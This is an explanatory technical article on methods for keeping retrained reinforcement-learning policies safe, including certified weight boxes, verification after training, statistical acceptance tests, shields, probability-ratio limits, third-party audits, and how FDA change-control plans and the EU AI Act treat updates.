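One clear advantage of checking afterwards is that it can accept safe policies that no safe box around the source weights contains. In the small example network from the earlier sections, a check would accept the policy with p = 5 and q = 4, although no safe box contains both that policy and the original.

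The check has to come after the last update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026) proves that a language model's good answers to a fixed set of test queries guarantee nothing about how it will behave after an update.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that full re-evaluation after every update is often impractical, because it takes too much computation or time, or because the old data are no longer accessible. Running a classifier on 10,000 stored comments is quick, but if the evaluation needs new clinical measurements, physical trials or patient records that a hospital has since deleted, proving a whole box of parameters safe once could save a lot of work.

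### Proofs about the finished network

A check after training can also cover states that nobody can list. The weights are fixed by then and only the state varies, which is the standard problem in neural network verification.

For the robot in an earlier section, the unsafe action leads the best safe one by 1 − 100·|x − 0.05|, and tests at x = 0 and x = 0.1 missed the unsafe behaviour. An exact verifier splits the range at x = 0.05, where the ReLU units switch on or off, so that the lead is a straight line on each side. On the left, the lead is 100x − 4, which rises to 1 at x = 0.05, so the verifier finds that the robot takes the unsafe action there.

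Every additional ReLU unit can double the number of pieces, so practical verifiers compute rough bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose to be conclusive. Finding good splits can take most of the time, and an engineer who retrains often can reuse them.

In the earlier network, for example, the safe actions "left" and "right" have the logits h and 2 − h, and the unsafe action "down" always has the logit 0.9. If h is now the state and ranges from 0 to 2, the first proof again has to split the range at h = 1.

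Retraining then changes the three logits to 1.02h, 2 − 0.98h and 0.93. The verifier keeps the split and recomputes the bounds. "Right" scores at least 1.02 in the lower half and "left" at least 1.02 in the upper half, so the new policy passes without another search. If "down" had risen to 1.05, both halves would have correctly failed, because "down" would win at h = 1. After a large change in the weights, the old splits may be useless, and the verifier then has to start again.

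### Acceptance tests from data

When the network is too large to verify, or the environment too complicated to describe, an engineer can run the new policy and count failures. *SPoRt* gives a simple rule for this. If N independent runs contain no violation, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of a violation in another run is at most ε, where

β = (1 − ε)^N

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a violation per run is at most 1 percent takes 299 runs without a violation. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent takes almost 30,000 such runs. If one of the 299 runs has a violation, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

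Such a test would be nearly useless for a greedy agent on ice that isn't slippery, because every run from the same start follows the same route and 299 runs give no more information than one. The agent could still be unsafe on a square beside the route, and the check of all eight squares would find this.

The test runs must also take place somewhere harmless. High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids running the new policy at all by reusing recorded runs of the old one. It gives each recorded run the weight

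w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the first recorded action and 1.2 times as likely to take the second, the run gets a weight of 2.4. The weighted average over the runs estimates the new policy's performance. The engineer computes a lower confidence limit for that performance and accepts the policy only if the limit is high enough, for instance above the old policy's performance.

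Long runs make the estimate unreliable. With a ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps, a run gets a weight of more than 3,000 and can outweigh all the others. If the old policy never took a certain action, its records can't show what happens when the new policy takes it.

Thomas and colleagues later generalised the idea to Seldonian algorithms, which they named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes each requirement as a function g that is zero or below when the model is acceptable, and chooses a tolerated chance of error β. The algorithm must then satisfy

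Pr( g(θ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − β

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and a separate part to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

The engineer can safely retrain until an exact check passes, because an unsafe policy fails it every time. With a statistical test, each attempt adds another chance of accepting an unsafe policy. If the test wrongly accepts an unsafe policy 5 percent of the time, and she tests 14 unsafe policies on fresh data each time, the chance that at least one passes is 51 percent. To keep the overall chance of a wrong acceptance at or below β, she has to divide β among the attempts, which makes each test harder to pass.

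### How a shield looks ahead

The simple shield for the frozen lake only has to look one move ahead. In their 2017 paper, Alshiekh and colleagues build shields for rules that involve several steps, such as the rule that the valve must stay open for three seconds.

Suppose the valve fills a tank that overflows above 10 litres, and the level rises by up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. Opening the valve at 5 litres is unsafe, because it then has to stay open for three seconds in total and the level could reach 11. Looking only one second ahead would miss this, because the level can reach only 7 in that time.

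To build the shield, a program combines a model of the tank with a counter for the seconds the valve must still stay open. It then solves the safety game backwards from the overflow. The level must be at most 8 litres with one second to go, 6 with two, and 4 with three. The shield therefore blocks "open" whenever the tank holds more than 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can sit either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. Either version can work from the start of training, so an engineer with a map of the new lake could use one to keep the agent out of the new holes while it learns. A certificate for the old lake can't do this.

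Synthesis takes more computation as the model grows. The tank with 11 whole-number levels and four counter values has 44 combined states, and each additional quantity the rule depends on multiplies that number.

### Correcting continuous actions

For a robot whose actions are real numbers, such as forces or steering angles, a shield can replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is also a projection, but of one action instead of the weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that this projection can interfere with learning.

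The nearest safe action isn't always the best one. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. It can safely pass 1 metre to the left at a cost of 5, or 1.2 metres to the right at a cost of 2. The projection sends it left because that is the smaller change. Gros and colleagues recommend directly choosing the safe action with the lowest learned cost.

Shielding can also cause errors in policy-gradient methods. If the first component of an action may not exceed 1 and the policy proposes (1.5, 0.3), the robot carries out (1, 0.3). Raising the 1.5 slightly would change nothing, so the true gradient in that component is zero, but a program that ignores the shield may compute a nonzero one. Gros and colleagues derive a correction that removes the blocked directions from the gradient. A certified box avoids this mismatch because the policy with the clipped weights is also the one that runs.

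Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build the projection into the policy network, so that training takes it into account. Their shield also needs no table of safe states. It relies on a backup policy that can bring the robot back to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time.
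2. It computes how each possible action would change the safety margins along that simulated path.
3. It replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible.

Reinforcement learning trains the part of the backup policy that steers back to the small region. That part needs no proof of its own, because the simulation shows at every step whether it would succeed. In tests on a simulated vehicle and on a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, Yun and colleagues report 100 percent safety and better performance than every baseline. Verifying a set of safe states in advance is very difficult in ten dimensions. But the method requires exact, deterministic equations of the robot's motion, which a real quadrotor in gusty wind doesn't follow exactly.

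Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, try to avoid run-time correction. Their agent chooses from a small library of controllers instead of controlling a quadcopter's motors directly. The designer has shown that each controller is stable, so every choice is supposed to be safe. But the published proof has a gap. It uses a separate Lyapunov function for each controller, so it establishes a separate safe region for each, not a single region that is safe under all of them. This matters because switching quickly between stable controllers can still make a system unstable.

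### What a shield can hide

A shield can keep an agent safe even when its policy is terrible, but it can also hide how bad the policy has become. Anisimov and colleagues make this one of their main objections to shielding, because the shielded agent stays out of the holes even though the policy alone would no longer avoid them.

As long as the policy and a working shield stay together, it makes no practical difference which of them prevents a fall. But an agent that relies on the shield can fall if someone copies the policy to a device without the shield, switches the shield off for maintenance, or forgets to update its map. The shield may also miss some unsafe steps. Suppose the policy is unsafe on one square that it crosses in every run, and the shield misses one step in 10,000. The agent then falls about once in 10,000 runs, while a policy that had kept its safe behaviour would not fall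 at all.

Forgetting can also make a shielded agent useless without making it dangerous. For example, the retrained policy's top action on square 9 might be "up", into the hole on square 5. The shield then sends the agent left instead, to square 8. If the policy's top action on square 8 is "right", the agent returns to square 9 and repeats this forever.

The engineer can detect most of this forgetting by counting how often the shield intervenes. The count misses squares that the agent doesn't visit, but she can also remove the shield in a simulator and check the policy on the full list.

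### A limit on the change in probabilities

*SPoRt* combines a bound known before training with a correction at every step. It starts from a base policy whose chance of a violation per run is at most ε_base. It then requires that the new policy never be more than α times as likely as the base policy to take any action:

π_new(a | s) / π_base(a | s) ≤ α

The new policy can then make a particular run of T steps at most α^T times as likely, because each action contributes at most a factor of α and the environment's own probabilities don't change. Adding up all the runs that contain a violation gives

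ε_new ≤ ε_base · α^T

This is the same product of ratios that high-confidence policy improvement uses as a weight, but with a limit on every factor. It requires no labels and no model of the environment. For the base policy in the experiments, ε_base was 0.9 percent, and the guaranteed limit on violations would be:

| α | 21 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
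| 1.05 | 2.5% | 10.3% | none |
| 1.12 | 9.7% | none | none |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100 percent. To keep runs short, the researchers let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often as usual and limited each run to 21 steps.

The robot had to reach a goal without hitting a hazard. With α = 1.12, its average fell only from 14.0 steps to 13.7, while the guarantee weakened to about 10 percent. The bound is also very loose. When the researchers trained a policy under the limit with α = 100, the robot was 14 percent faster, and based on 1,000 test runs, its risk of a violation was still at most about 2.5 percent.

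The limit applies equally to safe and unsafe actions. With α = 1.12, the probability of a safe action can rise from 22 to 24.6 percent, and that of an unsafe one from 3 to 3.4 percent. A greedy base policy could not change at all, because it gives every action but one a probability of zero, and any finite multiple of zero is still zero. The method therefore needs a base policy that still tries different actions, whereas SafeAdapt's guarantee requires a greedy agent.

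The training program adjusts the network freely, and a separate calculation then projects the network's proposed action probabilities onto the permitted set at each step. The projection takes milliseconds, but like a shield, it has to keep running after training.

| | Certified box | Check afterwards | Shield | Limit on probability ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must know | Every critical state and its safe actions | The same list, a formal rule, or enough test data | A model and a rule, or sufficient labels | How often a base policy fails |
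| When she pays | Mostly before retraining | After each retraining | At every step in use | Before retraining and at every step |
| What happens on failure | No usable box, or the agent can't learn the new task | She rejects the trained policy | The agent may get stuck, or fall if the shield breaks | The bound becomes too weak to use |
| What she must trust | Labels, bounds, and clipping or an audit | The rule or data, and the checker | Model, sensors and shield | Test runs, projection, and an unchanged environment |
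| Can the policy move far from the old one? | Only inside the box | Yes | Yes | Only within the ratio |

### Combining the methods

A shield can supply the labels for a box. In the tank example, it would mark "open" as unsafe above 4 litres, which a rule that looks only one second ahead would miss. If the network's input includes the counter, an engineer could then certify a region of policies that satisfy the three-second rule without a shield at run time.

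She could also keep the shield alongside the box. The box preserves safe behaviour on the old lake if the shield fails, and the shield protects the agent on the new lake, where the certificate doesn't apply. But if both use the same map and the map omits a hole, neither will stop the agent from stepping into it.

A box can also save work in later checks. If the retrained weights lie inside it, the engineer can accept them immediately. If they don't, she can run a full verification before rejecting them, because the policy may still be safe.

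This makes it possible for an outside auditor to approve a retrained model without seeing how the developer trained it:

1. Before retraining, the auditor recomputes the safety bound for the box and keeps the two limits for each weight.
2. The developer retrains the model in private, with any data and any algorithm.
3. The auditor compares the delivered weights with the limits.
4. She records a cryptographic hash of the accepted file, a short fingerprint that lets her recognise it later.

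The third step takes 11,200 comparisons for the Frozen Lake policy's 5,600 weights. In the small example network, the auditor would accept the clipped weights (v, p, q) = (1.05, 1.627, 1.297) and send (1, 5, 4) for full verification, although both are safe.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's training code, or even know whether it clipped the weights. She needs the old task's data only for the first step and never needs the new data. Without the fingerprint, a developer could submit one file and deploy another. She also has to confirm that the program running the network hasn't changed, since the same weights can behave differently if, for example, the program feeds in the inputs in a different order.

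Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could support terms of use for people who fine-tune a published model. A publisher could, for example, let customers keep using its name only if their weights stay in the box. For now, this is realistic only for small networks or for a small trainable part of a large one.

### Where approval in advance has legal weight

Since 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

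FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current advice on such plans for devices with AI. A plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. The guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes FDA's reminder that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Legal force comes from the statute and from the approval of a particular plan.

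Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer's plan for updating a device can specify tests to run after each retraining, so checking afterwards fits the rules. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the approach as permitting planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe, which makes a certified box sound more necessary than it is. A box could still be useful in a plan, because it defines exactly which weight changes are allowed and gives evidence that the device will keep its accuracy on the original patients. The manufacturer would still have to test how well the device works on new patients. The modified device also has to keep its intended use, so a plan can't cover retraining for an entirely different medical purpose.

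Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. A provider could record the limits of a certified box there, although the article doesn't mention boxes or require a mathematical proof.

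It is less clear whether this sentence covers a model that a company retrains offline and ships as a new version, since that model doesn't learn while in use. The Act's general definition may help, because it counts a change as substantial only if the change was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through its Digital Omnibus on AI. A provider should check the article's current wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version (2026) before relying on the exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems. The requirements that a conformity assessment tests will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I.
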